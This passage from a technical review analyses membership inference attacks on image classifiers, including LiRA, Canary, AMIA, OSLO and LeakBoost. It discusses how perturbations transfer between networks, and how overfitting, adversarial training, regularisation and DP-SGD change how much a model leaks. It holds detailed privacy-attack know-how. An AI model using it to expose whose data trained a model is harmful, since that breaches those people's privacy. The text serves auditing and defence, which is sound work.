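AMIA's advantage over offline LiRA, where it is real, may come more from the extra shadow models than from the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with the wide ResNet, Wen and colleagues measured a TPR at 1% FPR of 9.9% for offline LiRA, 17.8% for online LiRA and 22.0% for online Canary. About two thirds of Canary's lead over offline LiRA therefore came from having models trained on the candidate, and one third from the perturbation. The perturbation contributed a fifth of the lead on CIFAR-100 and half on MNIST. Online LiRA's 4.0% on MNIST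 is also well inside the confidence interval for AMIA's 6%, although the networks were different.

### Optimising a query on the target itself

An attacker who has the target's weights can optimise a query on the target directly, without shadow models to overfit. *LeakBoost* starts from random noise and adjusts it until the target's internal activations resemble those that the candidate produces. It minimises

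Σ λ_ℓ · d(e_ℓ(x′), e_ℓ(x)),

where e_ℓ is the activation of layer ℓ, d measures the distance between two activations, and λ_ℓ is the layer's weight. The attacker then gives the resulting image to an existing membership test in place of the candidate. The best partner was GLiR, a test that looks at the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights.

*LeakBoost* raised AUROC from between 53 and 62 to between 81 and 88 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These gains are much larger than Canary's, but they start from near-chance results and come mainly with gradient-based tests, which require the target's weights. It is also less clear why the method works, because its objective does not refer to membership, whereas Canary's directly rewards a difference between models trained with and without the candidate. Short optimisation with small steps worked best, so the most useful images were those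 the search had not moved very far towards matching the candidate.

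## Transfer to other models and other architectures

The OSLO, Canary and AMIA attacks, unlike LeakBoost, compute the perturbation on the attacker's own models and rely on the target responding the same way. Whether it does depends on the perturbation's purpose and on how closely the attacker's models resemble the target.

### Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

Networks trained on similar data learn similar functions, so near any given picture their losses tend to rise in similar directions. The gradient of network j can be split into a part c that all such networks share and a part e that is peculiar to one training run:

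g_j = c + e_j.

Suppose the shared and network-specific parts of each gradient are equally long, and the network-specific parts of different networks are at right angles to each other, as random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are. The gradients of any two networks then have a cosine of 0.5. A small perturbation along one network's gradient raises the second network's loss half as much as a perturbation of the same size along the second network's own gradient.

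Several surrogates do better than one, because averaging their gradients shrinks the peculiar parts and leaves the shared part alone. With K surrogates, the effect on a new network, as a fraction of what its own gradient would achieve, is

1/√(2(1 + 1/K)).

This gives 50% for one surrogate, 61% for three and 68% for twelve, and the figure can never exceed 71%. Real networks will have different proportions, but the pattern agrees with Ali and colleagues, who say that perturbations computed on an ensemble of networks transfer much better than those computed on one.

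Other standard techniques also make the perturbation depend less on the quirks of one network. Some add momentum, so that each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps, and others blend in images from other classes. Peng and colleagues found that the choice among these techniques made little difference to OSLO.

An attacker who only wants the target to make a mistake can also make up for poor transfer with a larger perturbation. If the perturbation is half as effective on the target, doubling its size roughly restores the effect.

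### What a membership query has to carry over

Ali and colleagues justify AMIA by the fact that perturbations that fool one network often fool others. But AMIA needs more than an error to transfer. Write the change in φ, the rescaled confidence, that a perturbation causes in model j as

change in φ = C + m_j·D + E_j,

where m_j is 1 if the model trained on the candidate and 0 if it did not. C is the average change in models that never saw the candidate, D is the extra effect of having trained on it, and E_j is the individual model's deviation. In the earlier worked example, the perturbation lowered φ from 3 to 0.5 in models trained without the candidate and from 4 to 3 in models trained with it. C was therefore −2.5 and D was 1.5.

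An ordinary transfer attack needs only a large negative C. Canary and AMIA need D to be large compared with the spread of E. AMIA's objective subtracts one group of shadow models from the other, which cancels C and leaves only D. OSLO requires less because it is not designed to create a D. It needs the right C for each picture and relies on the target's own training to make members more resistant.

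A larger perturbation helps with C but not with D. As long as the networks are roughly linear, doubling the perturbation doubles both D and E, so the two groups become no easier to tell apart once E accounts for most of the spread. Beyond the roughly linear range, the search increasingly exploits quirks of the shadow models. This may be why Canary and AMIA both work best with small perturbation bounds.

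There is some reason to expect D to transfer. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two models trained on the same example often have similar decision boundaries near it. They also found that Canary became more successful as they widened the network, and wider networks are known to have more reproducible boundaries. But a wider network may also memorise more of its training data, which would help any membership attack, and this weakens the evidence from width.

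Wen and colleagues always gave the shadow models the target's architecture and training recipe, so they did not test a mismatch. Even without a mismatch, Canary's gain over LiRA may not generalize. Du and colleagues reran Canary on other networks. The table gives TPR at 0.1% FPR for the online forms of both attacks. The first four targets are ResNet-50 image classifiers, and the last two are simpler networks trained on shopping records (Purchase) and hospital records (Texas).

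| Dataset | LiRA | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.01% | 1.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.03% | 6.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.60% | 2.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.03% | 18.32% |
| Purchase | 11.33% | 11.43% |
| Texas | 24.24% | 24.36% |

Canary is ahead of LiRA in five of six rows, but never by more than 0.3 points. The two attacks were also about level in the offline setting, where LiRA scored 0.94% and Canary 0.93% on CIFAR-10. Wen and colleagues had measured an online gain of four points on CIFAR-10, at 1% FPR and on a wide ResNet.

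The stricter false positive rate explains part of the difference. Du and colleagues also trained their targets with measures against overfitting, and they may not have retuned Canary's settings for the new networks. The comparison was probably also unequal, because training the shadow models on MNIST took 8.6 hours for Canary and 14.3 for LiRA, which suggests that Canary had fewer of them. Matching LiRA with fewer models would be an advantage, but optimising Canary's queries took another 14 hours. Du and colleagues were promoting their own attack, but they had no obvious reason to favour LiRA over Canary.

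### AMIA's reuse test

To test whether the attacks could be reused, Ali and colleagues applied the shadow models, fitted curves and perturbations from their main experiment to ten "unknown" convolutional networks trained on the same dataset as the target. They plotted the mean of each attack's running average TPR across the ten networks.

Ali and colleagues rank AMIA as the most transferable attack overall, followed by E-AMIA and offline LiRA, which are about equal, and then EMIA. At low false positive rates, AMIA did best on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but offline LiRA did best on CIFAR-10, ahead of both new attacks. EMIA also did better than AMIA on part of the MNIST curve.

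Attacking another network from the same training procedure is hardly a test of transfer for AMIA and offline LiRA, because neither attack uses the target model in its preparation. The new network should be no harder to attack than the original. Ali and colleagues attribute AMIA's success to the transferability of adversarial perturbations, but AMIA's shadow models trained on the candidates could explain the result here too.

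The experiment is more useful as a repetition of the main one, because ten targets give about ten times as many outcomes as one, although they share the same 200 candidates and shadow models. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shadow models, AMIA and offline LiRA performed similarly on the original target, but offline LiRA's clear lead across the ten targets suggests it is the better attack in that setting. The experiment also makes AMIA's lead on the two simpler datasets somewhat more credible.

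Transfer is a real test for EMIA and E-AMIA because they train their shadow models on the original target's outputs, which can make the attacks less accurate on other models. As a made-up example, suppose that, for one candidate, φ varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1, and that training on the candidate raises φ by 1.5. Shadow models that imitate network A vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around a mean that suits A. That mean varies from one imitated network to the next with a standard deviation of 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the attacker uses the imitators of A on an unrelated network B, the error combines B's own variation with the variation in that mean.

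| Shadow models | Standard deviation of the error | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, used on any network | 1 | 20% |
| Imitating A, used on A | 0.6 | 57% |
| Imitating A, used on B | √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.28 | 12% |

Imitating A helps the attack on A but makes the attack on B worse than imitating no model. The result in the last row also depends on the attacker setting a new threshold for B. With the threshold chosen for A, the attack would wrongly flag about 14% of non-members instead of 1%. EMIA's poor results on the ten networks fit this account, as does E-AMIA's tendency to do better than AMIA where EMIA did better and worse where EMIA did worse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because EMIA found no members at low false positive rates even on its own target.

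How much the imitation should hurt depends on which images each of the ten networks trained on, and the paper does not specify this. "Trained on the same dataset" could mean that each network got its own random half of the images. Each candidate would then be in the training data of some networks and not others, and the attack would have to detect membership separately for each network. The phrase could also mean that all ten networks trained on the same images as the original target and differed only in their random starting weights. Membership would then be the same for every network, the networks would resemble the original more closely, and an attack could score well by repeating its original answers.

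The paper also describes only one convolutional design, so the ten networks probably all used it. The result therefore supports reusing the attack on networks trained in the same way, but it is not evidence that the attack works across architectures. Reuse could still save an auditor a lot of work. If a company retrains a model every month with the same recipe, the auditor could prepare AMIA once and then send each new version one query per candidate.

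### OSLO's mismatched surrogates

In OSLO's standard set-up, Peng and colleagues used models whose architectures differed from the target's. When the target was a ResNet18, they computed perturbations on an Inception network, a ResNeXt50 and a PreActResNet18, and checked them on DenseNet121, VGG13 and ShuffleNetV2 networks. When the target was a DenseNet121, they replaced the DenseNets among the validation models with ResNet18s. OSLO's large lead over earlier label-only attacks therefore did not depend on knowing the target's architecture.

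But some of the surrogates had architectures similar to that of the ResNet18 target. PreActResNet18 is a ResNet18 with the operations inside each block in a different order, and ResNeXt50 is also closely related. The DenseNet121 target is a somewhat harder test, since no other network in the set shares its pattern of connections. OSLO's lead was smaller there, but at 1% FPR it still found 2 to 12 times as many members as earlier attacks, compared with 3 to 16 times as many on ResNet18.

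Peng and colleagues also tried different combinations of architectures as source and validation models. The choice did not significantly change the trade-off between precision and the share of members found. For some combinations, lowering τ past a certain point stopped improving precision, and training more validation models of each type helped. The paper does not include a run with surrogates of the target's own architecture, which would show how much the mismatch weakens the attack.

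In a further experiment, the attacker's surrogates also used a different training algorithm from the target. Peng and colleagues trained ResNet18 targets on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the surrogates with Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight. At 1% FPR, OSLO found 10.0% of members when the target's learning rate was 0.01 and 9.2% when it was 0.1. Its best precision was 95.9% and 95.3%, respectively.

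When the target also used Adam, OSLO found 7.8% of members at 0.9% FPR, with a best precision of 96.2%. The optimizer mismatch therefore did no visible harm, but these results don't establish that it helped. The SGD targets may have leaked more, and with 1,000 members in the test, the 95% confidence intervals for 7.8% and 10.0% overlap. Attacking the same SGD targets with SGD surrogates would have isolated the effect of the mismatch.

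It makes sense that OSLO tolerates a different architecture or optimiser, because the change mainly affects C, the perturbation's effect on networks that never saw the picture. The validation models come from three architectures, so a perturbation that defeats all of them is likely to defeat a fourth. An attacker worried about the remaining mismatch can lower τ and accept finding fewer members. Attacks that need a difference between two groups of models can't be adjusted this way. Peng and colleagues describe YOQO, which uses shadow models trained with and without the candidate, as sensitive to differences in architecture.

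Peng and colleagues name OSLO's need for data like the target's as a limitation, and suggest that synthetic data could ease it.

### Shadow models trained with the wrong settings

LiRA can be used to study mismatch between the shadow models and the target model without any perturbation. Canary and AMIA rely on the same kind of shadow models and fitted curves, so whatever damages LiRA probably damages them too.

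In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which the attacker does not know the target's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. As targets, they used large networks pretrained on a big public image collection and fine-tuned them on 50 or 100 pictures per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One was a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates the patches to each other. They tuned the learning rate and the batch size (the number of pictures per training step).

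An attacker who doesn't know the target's settings can choose the ones that give each shadow model the best accuracy, as the target's owner presumably did. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA then found on average only a quarter as many members as when the attacker knew them. Two equally accurate models can fit their training pictures to different degrees, and the fit determines where the two bell curves lie. Tuning each shadow model separately probably also made the curves wider.

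Pradhan and colleagues' alternative, KL-LiRA, chooses settings that make the shadow models' outputs look like the target's:

1. Tune a few models for accuracy on different shadow datasets, to get a list of plausible settings.
2. Train at least one shadow model with each setting on the list.
3. Query the target with the shadow model's training pictures, and fit one Gaussian to the target's scores and another to the shadow model's.
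4. Compute how far apart the two Gaussians are, and keep the setting with the smallest average distance.
5. Train the remaining shadow models with that setting and run LiRA as usual.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two Gaussians is

½[(μ_S − μ_T)²/σ_S² + σ_T²/σ_S² − ln(σ_T²/σ_S²) − 1],

where T stands for the target and S for the shadow model. It is zero when the means and variances agree. If the standard deviations are both 1 and the means differ by 1, it is 0.5.

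With this method, LiRA found almost as many members as when the attacker knew the settings, so keeping the learning rate secret adds little privacy. The method needed about 16 plausible settings, with one model trained for each. By Pradhan and colleagues' formulas, an attack with 128 shadow models and 20 trials per tuning run requires training 447 models. Tuning every shadow model for accuracy requires training 2,560 models and works much worse.

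Not knowing the architecture hurt the attack far more. When Pradhan and colleagues attacked one architecture with shadow models of the other, TPR at 0.1% FPR fell by nearly 93%, so an attack that would have found 10% of members would find less than 1%. Matching the scores did not make up for the difference in architecture, although KL-LiRA still found 75% more members than the accuracy-based version.

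If the shadow models and the target have different architectures, the shadow models could also misestimate how much a perturbation changes the target's φ. In the worked example, the perturbation lowers φ by 2.5 in shadow models trained without the candidate. Suppose a target of another architecture never saw the candidate, and its φ falls by only 0.5, from 3 to 2.5. That value is much closer to the mean of the "with" curve, 3, than to the mean of the "without" curve, 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.5 in favour of membership, even though the candidate is a non-member. A new threshold could correct for a shift that affected every candidate equally, since the ranking would not change, but no single threshold can correct for differences between pictures, some of which will be much easier for one architecture than for another.

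### Models that imitate the target

OSLO's results suggest that using a different architecture from the target's does little harm, while Pradhan and colleagues' results suggest that it severely weakens LiRA. Du and colleagues' imitative attack helps explain the contrast. Like LiRA, it doesn't perturb the candidate, but it trains its models to reproduce the target's output on each picture. They report that a mismatched architecture had only a minor effect on it.

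For every class i, the attack compares the imitator's probability f with the target's probability t, and minimises

Σ w_i · (log f_i − log t_i)².

The weights w are larger for the correct class and for the wrong class to which the target assigns the highest probability, because the attack later measures the gap between those two. With ten classes, the two together receive about half of the total weight.

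After 100 epochs, the imitator approximates the target's behaviour on pictures outside its training set. The attacker then trains it for another 20 epochs on 100 pictures per class with their true labels. The imitator's confidence on these pictures stands in for the confidence that the target would have on members. If s is the target's score on a candidate, and s_out and s_in are the averages for non-members and stand-in members, the membership score is

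(s − s_out)² − (s − s_in)².

It is high when the target's score is far from the non-member average and close to the member average.

Against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this attack found 3.42% of members at 0.1% FPR in the offline setting using ten imitators, compared with 1.46% using ordinary shadow models instead. Making the models resemble the target more than doubled the TPR, while optimising the query made no measurable difference in the same study.

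KL-LiRA also matches the target's outputs, but only their mean and variance over a whole dataset. A transformer and a ResNet can have the same average confidence even when different pictures are hard for each. Imitation matches the outputs on each picture, so the imitator can learn which pictures are hard for the target, even if others would have been harder for its own architecture. The choice of networks also matters. Du and colleagues used four convolutional architectures, which are probably more alike than a ResNet and a vision transformer.

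Imitating the target model doesn't remove the attacker's need for data similar to the target's. Du and colleagues saw a noticeable drop in attack performance when the attacker's images came from a different distribution than the target's, as earlier work had for other attacks.

The attacker has to repeat imitation for every new target. On CIFAR-10, this took 6.7 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while offline LiRA with 256 shadow models took 142 hours. LiRA can reuse its shadow models for any number of targets with the same training recipe, so it takes less time per target than imitation after about 21 targets. Imitation is the better choice for an auditor who needs to test one model, but one who tests hundreds of similar models may do better with ordinary shadow models, even though each attack is weaker.

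### Beyond small image classifiers

Ali et al., Peng et al. and Wen et al. tested their attacks only on convolutional image classifiers. In a rare test of an optimised query on other data, Du et al. ran Canary on shopping and hospital records. Canary gained about a tenth of a percentage point in the online setting. Offline, it did slightly worse than LiRA on shopping records (0.04% against 0.06%) and slightly better on hospital records (0.19% against 0.17%). Wen et al. had expected such data, and text, to be difficult.

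The closest evidence on larger systems comes from fine-tuned vision transformers, and it covers only attacks that do not adversarially perturb their queries. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such attacks on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, using shadow models that shared the target's hyperparameters. LiRA was the strongest in most experiments. Most of the attacks became weaker as the number of training images per class rose.

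Bai and colleagues also found that LiRA behaved differently on two networks with the same architecture, one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the other pretrained, with its last layer fine-tuned on the same images. The results for Canary, AMIA and OSLO may therefore not carry over to fine-tuned models, even ones with the same architecture.

Perturbations could transfer either better or worse when the owner retrains only the last layer of a public network. The attacker can download the other layers and use them in every shadow model. A perturbation would then change the features reaching the last layer identically in the shadow models and the target, and the models could differ only in how they weigh those features. That should make surrogate-to-target transfer easier. An attacker who guessed the wrong public network would lose this advantage. The 93% loss that Pradhan and colleagues measured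 came from such a mismatch, in experiments where only the last layer was retrained.

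## How overfitting and adversarial training of the target change the result

How well a membership attack works depends heavily on the target's training. The same attack can look strong on a model that overfits and useless on one that does not. Training the target to resist adversarial examples also changes the result.

### Overfitted targets

Researchers usually train the target on half of a public dataset, since they need the rest for non-members and shadow models. Less data widens the gap between training and test accuracy. Ali and colleagues tested AMIA on these three targets:

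| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 64.6% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.2% | 90.6% | 54% |
| MNIST | 99.9% | 98.6% | 51% |

The halved training set, which Ali and colleagues blame for the low CIFAR-10 test accuracy, can only be part of the reason. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022; a different team from the one behind DHAttack) also trained on about half of CIFAR-10 and reached 92.8% with a ResNet-18. They randomly cropped and mirrored the training pictures, and without that step test accuracy was at least 8.4 points lower, even with other kinds of augmentation. AMIA's small network and training recipe probably explain more of the 32-point gap than the missing data.

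Li and Zhang varied overfitting by training six targets per dataset on training sets of different sizes. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 target, the correctness baseline had an AUROC of 81.5, which implies a gap of 63 points between training and test accuracy. The average ℓ2 change HopSkipJump needed to alter the label was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Li and Zhang also used random noise to estimate a lower bound on each image's distance from the decision boundary. This bound averaged 0.139 for members and 0.120 for non-members on the least overfitted target, and 0.181 and 0.091 on the most overfitted. The difference did not grow steadily between these two targets, and the averages were nearly equal on the second most overfitted target.

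### Leakage without much overfitting

A small gap does not mean that nobody is exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) notes that even models that are not overfitted can leak a small subset of their training data. The reason becomes clearer with a measure called the memorisation score, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work:

memorisation of (x, y) = Pr[correct on x when trained with it] − Pr[correct on x when trained without it].

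The score is high for unusual pictures that a model gets right only if it has trained on them. Its average over the training set is almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy, so it is about 0.013 for AMIA's MNIST target. The network could have memorised 1.3% of its pictures completely, or all of them very slightly. The correctness baseline would do equally badly in both cases, but a good attack could find many of the fully memorised pictures at a low false positive rate.

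Li and colleagues measured the correlation between leakage and the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of augmentation. It was 0.71 for a simple attack that thresholds the model's highest confidence, but 0.22 for LiRA. Simple attacks were also least likely to flag the members that the model had memorised most. On CIFAR-100, the loss attack was 75.5% accurate but found 0.14% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while LiRA was 80.3% accurate and found 25.7%.

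### Do optimised perturbations help most on models that generalise well?

Ali and colleagues claim that, against networks that do not overfit, AMIA and E-AMIA are much more effective than earlier attacks. They cite results in which AMIA beat offline LiRA on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while offline LiRA was mostly ahead on CIFAR-10.

The three datasets differ in much more than overfitting, and E-AMIA does not fit the pattern. It found the most members on CIFAR-10, where the target was overfitted, and its lead over offline LiRA was larger there than on MNIST, where the target generalised best. AMIA's lead on the simpler datasets could also come from training its shadow models on the candidates, which should help especially when the target reveals the membership of only a few unusual pictures.

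Other studies offer little support for this claim. Wen and colleagues compared their Canary attack with online LiRA, which uses the same kinds of shadow models. By the TPR formula given earlier, the optimised query widened the gap between the two curves by about 0.13 standard deviations on handwritten digits, 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100. The gain was smallest on the hardest dataset, CIFAR-100, as the claim predicts, but it was not largest on the easiest, handwritten digits. Du and colleagues found almost no gain from Canary on any of these datasets. *LeakBoost* greatly improved membership tests that were close to chance on their own, but a weak test can be close to chance even if the target overfits.

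A better experiment would keep the dataset and the network the same, vary the size of the training set, and compare AMIA with online LiRA at each size. Until someone does that, the claim is a plausible guess based on three targets.

### Why adversarial training leaks membership

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on perturbed pictures. In the version that Mądry and colleagues proposed, each training step runs PGD on the current pictures and then adjusts the weights to classify the results correctly. The training minimises

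Σ max L(x + Δ, y), with no value of Δ larger than r,

where the sum runs over the training set and the maximum over all allowed perturbations Δ. It might seem that a model with steadier predictions would reveal less about its data. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found the opposite.

They attacked models trained with six defences against adversarial examples. Three train on perturbed pictures, and three compute a guaranteed bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation. The attack calls a candidate a member if the target's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues ran it once on the original picture and once on a version perturbed with PGD, normally using the same bound r as in training. They chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results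 for an ordinary wide ResNet and one trained with PGD at an r of 8/255:

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 99.99% |
| Test accuracy | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Training accuracy on perturbed pictures | 0% | 96.1% |
| Test accuracy on perturbed pictures | 0% | 46.6% |
| Attack accuracy, original picture | 57.4% | 74.9% |
| Attack accuracy, perturbed picture | 50.9% | 75.7% |

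The best attack's advantage, as Yeom and colleagues define it, rose from 15 points to 51. It rose from 14 to 29 points on Fashion-MNIST, and from 12 to 38 on a small set of face photographs, or to 52 with one of the guaranteed defences. On smartphone sensor readings, one of the few tests in this field that do not use images, it rose from 11 to 20 points.

This happens because the model learned to resist perturbations of its training pictures, but that robustness carried over to fewer than half of the test pictures, as the table shows. An attacker could perturb a candidate picture and call it a member if the target still labels it correctly. On these figures, that rule alone would be 74.7% accurate, almost as good as the attack that uses confidence scores. The correctness baseline, which applies the same rule to unperturbed pictures, would reach only 56.4%. The perturbed query is useless against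 the ordinary model, because the perturbation fools that model on members and non-members alike.

Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Song and colleagues varied the share of training pictures they perturbed. Raising it from half to all increased attack accuracy on original pictures from 67.2% to 74.9%, while test accuracy stayed close to 87%, so the wider gap in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the rise. In the second, they retrained the models without certain pictures, 60 in all, and compared the models' confidence on each picture before and after its removal. The removal changed the robust model's confidence more than the ordinary model's.

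A larger r in training increased the leakage too. The attack on perturbed pictures was 66.5% accurate at an r of 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. The attacker does not need to know r exactly. On the face photographs, attacks that used 9/255 or 10/255 did slightly better than attacks with the true value of 8/255.

Song and colleagues measured accuracy, which can hide what happens at low false positive rates (FPR), but their result also holds there under the LiRA attack. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training with PGD raised the true positive rate at 0.1% FPR from 8.2% to 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100. The shadow models used the same training method as the target, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows about the adversarial training.

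### Whether more robustness always means more leakage

Robustness can increase because the model fits its perturbed training images more closely or because it performs better on perturbed images it has never seen, and these have different effects on membership leakage. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, still states that leakage increases with robustness, which is too simple.

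Song and colleagues tested a regulariser that makes the network's outputs on original and perturbed pictures more alike. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised test accuracy on perturbed pictures from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the accuracy of the membership inference attack from 64.5% to 51.5%, but test accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell from 90.9% to 87.0%.

Li and colleagues likewise conclude that, among adversarially trained models, more robust ones do not necessarily leak more. One variant they tested, AWP, also perturbs the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 10.6% of the AWP model's members, less than half the share it identified with plain PGD training, at about the same test accuracy. The AWP model fit its training images less closely, with 93.2% training accuracy against 99.2%, which may explain much of the difference.

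A similar complication arises in model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models leak far less than their robustness would predict. It also warns that low measured leakage may only mean that the attack failed. OSLO provides an example of this for membership inference.

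### OSLO against adversarially trained targets

Peng and colleagues expected adversarial training to be a natural defence against OSLO, which classifies a candidate as a member if a perturbation computed on surrogate models fails to fool the target. They trained a CIFAR-10 target with an r of 4/255 and attacked it with two sets of surrogates. Precision in the table assumes that half of the candidates are members.

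| Target | Surrogates | τ | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 0.001 | 95.6% | 52.7% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 0.001 | 15.7% | 0.7% | 96% |

OSLO fails with ordinary surrogates because the perturbations are too weak for the adversarially trained target. Peng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes OSLO somewhat less effective but is not a sufficient defence.

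In the last row, where the attacker trains the surrogates adversarially too, OSLO finds twice as many members as it did on the ordinary target, at a similar false positive rate. With 1,000 members in each test, the difference is too large to be chance. This suggests that adversarial training made the target easier to attack, as Song and colleagues would predict, and that the target seemed protected earlier only because the surrogates had not been adversarially trained.

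Even the failed attack shows some of the extra leakage. At 95.6% TPR and 52.7% FPR, its accuracy is 71%, compared with 65% for the most accurate OSLO setting that Peng and colleagues report on the ordinary target. Adversarial training therefore appears to have helped the attacker if we measure accuracy, but to have stopped the attack if we measure TPR at 1% FPR. Song and colleagues also computed their perturbations on the target itself, with a bound chosen to suit it, so they avoided the mismatch.

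An owner could still gain some protection if attackers do not realise that the target is robust. However, adversarial training lowered the target's test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8% and raised its training time from 23 minutes to 85.

### Ordinary regularisation and early stopping

If overfitting causes much of the leakage, the obvious remedy is to reduce it. Common methods include L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Mild versions are often not enough. Ali and colleagues trained AMIA's CIFAR-10 target with L2 regularisation, and it still had the 32-point gap.

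Li and Zhang tested several defences against their boundary attack, each at three strengths. Strong L1 and L2 regularisation reduced the leakage but made the target much less accurate. Peng and colleagues also found that regularisation had to be strong to work against OSLO, and that it then lowered test accuracy. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* reports that L1 regularisation lowered LiRA's AUROC on a CIFAR-10 network from 68 to between 55 and 58.

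Some methods cost little accuracy, or even improve it, but their effect on privacy is hard to predict. Li and colleagues added several to the usual cropping and mirroring on CIFAR-100:

| Added method | Test accuracy | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Label smoothing (spreads a little of the label over the other classes) | 72.2% | 39.2% |
| Distillation (trains on another network's outputs) | 72.6% | 28.7% |
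| Random wrong labels for some pictures | 69.9% | 19.5% |

Label smoothing improved test accuracy and made the model leak more. On CIFAR-10, it reduced TPR from 8.2% to 5.2%. Wrong labels were the most effective of these methods on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by less than half a point, but LiRA still found a fifth of the members.

Data augmentation also has an unpredictable effect on leakage. Li and Zhang found that it reduced overfitting but not leakage, and they suggest that the model memorises the altered copies along with the originals. But Jebreel and Sánchez combined stronger measures against overfitting and got less leakage and better test accuracy. A model owner who tries these methods therefore has to measure leakage as well as accuracy.

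Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training pictures too closely. This should reduce membership leakage for the same reason that Song and colleagues found little leakage in models that fitted their training data poorly. Three of their robust Fashion-MNIST models reached only 75% to 90% training accuracy, and no attack on them was more than 52.7% accurate. But the three models' test accuracy was 6 to 18 points below the ordinary model's. The demanding defences caused the poor fit, so early stopping alone might lower test accuracy less.

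Some loss may be unavoidable, because earlier work cited by Li and colleagues shows that memorising unusual examples can help a model classify new ones. If a training set contains only one or two pictures of a rare kind, a model that does not memorise them may misclassify the next one.

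## Targets trained with differentially private SGD

Unlike regularisation and early stopping, differential privacy provably limits every possible attack, including future ones, but it usually reduces accuracy. DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee.

### The definition

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let M be a training algorithm, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one example, and S any set of possible models. Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, give the usual definition: M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

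Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ were both zero, no single example could affect the model, so the model could not learn anything. An ε of 1 allows one example to change the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of 2.7. δ covers rare events in which that limit fails, and Rahimian and colleagues suggest setting it to one over the number of training examples.

### One step of DP-SGD

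Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, set out the algorithm. Each step works like this:

1. Put every training example in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length c, by multiplying it by min(1, c/‖g‖).
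4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Move the weights against this noisy sum.

With the clipping threshold c set to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 is unchanged. Images that the network gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, so clipping mostly limits the influence of examples that the network would otherwise have to memorise. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, because without noise even a tiny contribution could be detectable.

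To measure how much one step can reveal about the candidate, suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum and knows every other example's gradient. The candidate shifts the sum by at most c, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σc. The attacker must therefore distinguish two normal distributions whose means are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. With σ = 2, the TPR formula used earlier for LiRA gives a TPR of at most 3.4% at 1% FPR.

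If the candidate took part in T steps, the gap could grow to √T/σ standard deviations. With σ at 2, that would be about 16 after 1,000 steps, which is no protection. Random batches prevent this because most steps don't use the candidate and the attacker doesn't know which ones do. A program called a privacy accountant combines q, σ and the number of steps into a total ε for a chosen δ. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 2,500 steps at an ε of 8 and 1,000 steps at an ε of 1. With batches of about 4,096 out of 49,500 pictures, each picture was used roughly 200 times in the first case and 80 in the second.

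### A ceiling on every attack

Let D contain the candidate and let D′ be the same dataset without it. For any attack, let S be the set of models on which the attack would call the candidate a member. The probability that training on D produces a model in S is then the attack's TPR, and the probability that training on D′ does so is its FPR. The definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This argument holds however the attack works, whether the attacker sends the original candidate, an optimised perturbation or thousands of HopSkipJump queries, or reads the weights directly. A different query changes which models belong to S, but the inequality holds for every S. It also holds if the attacker designs the query after studying the target, or knows every other training example.

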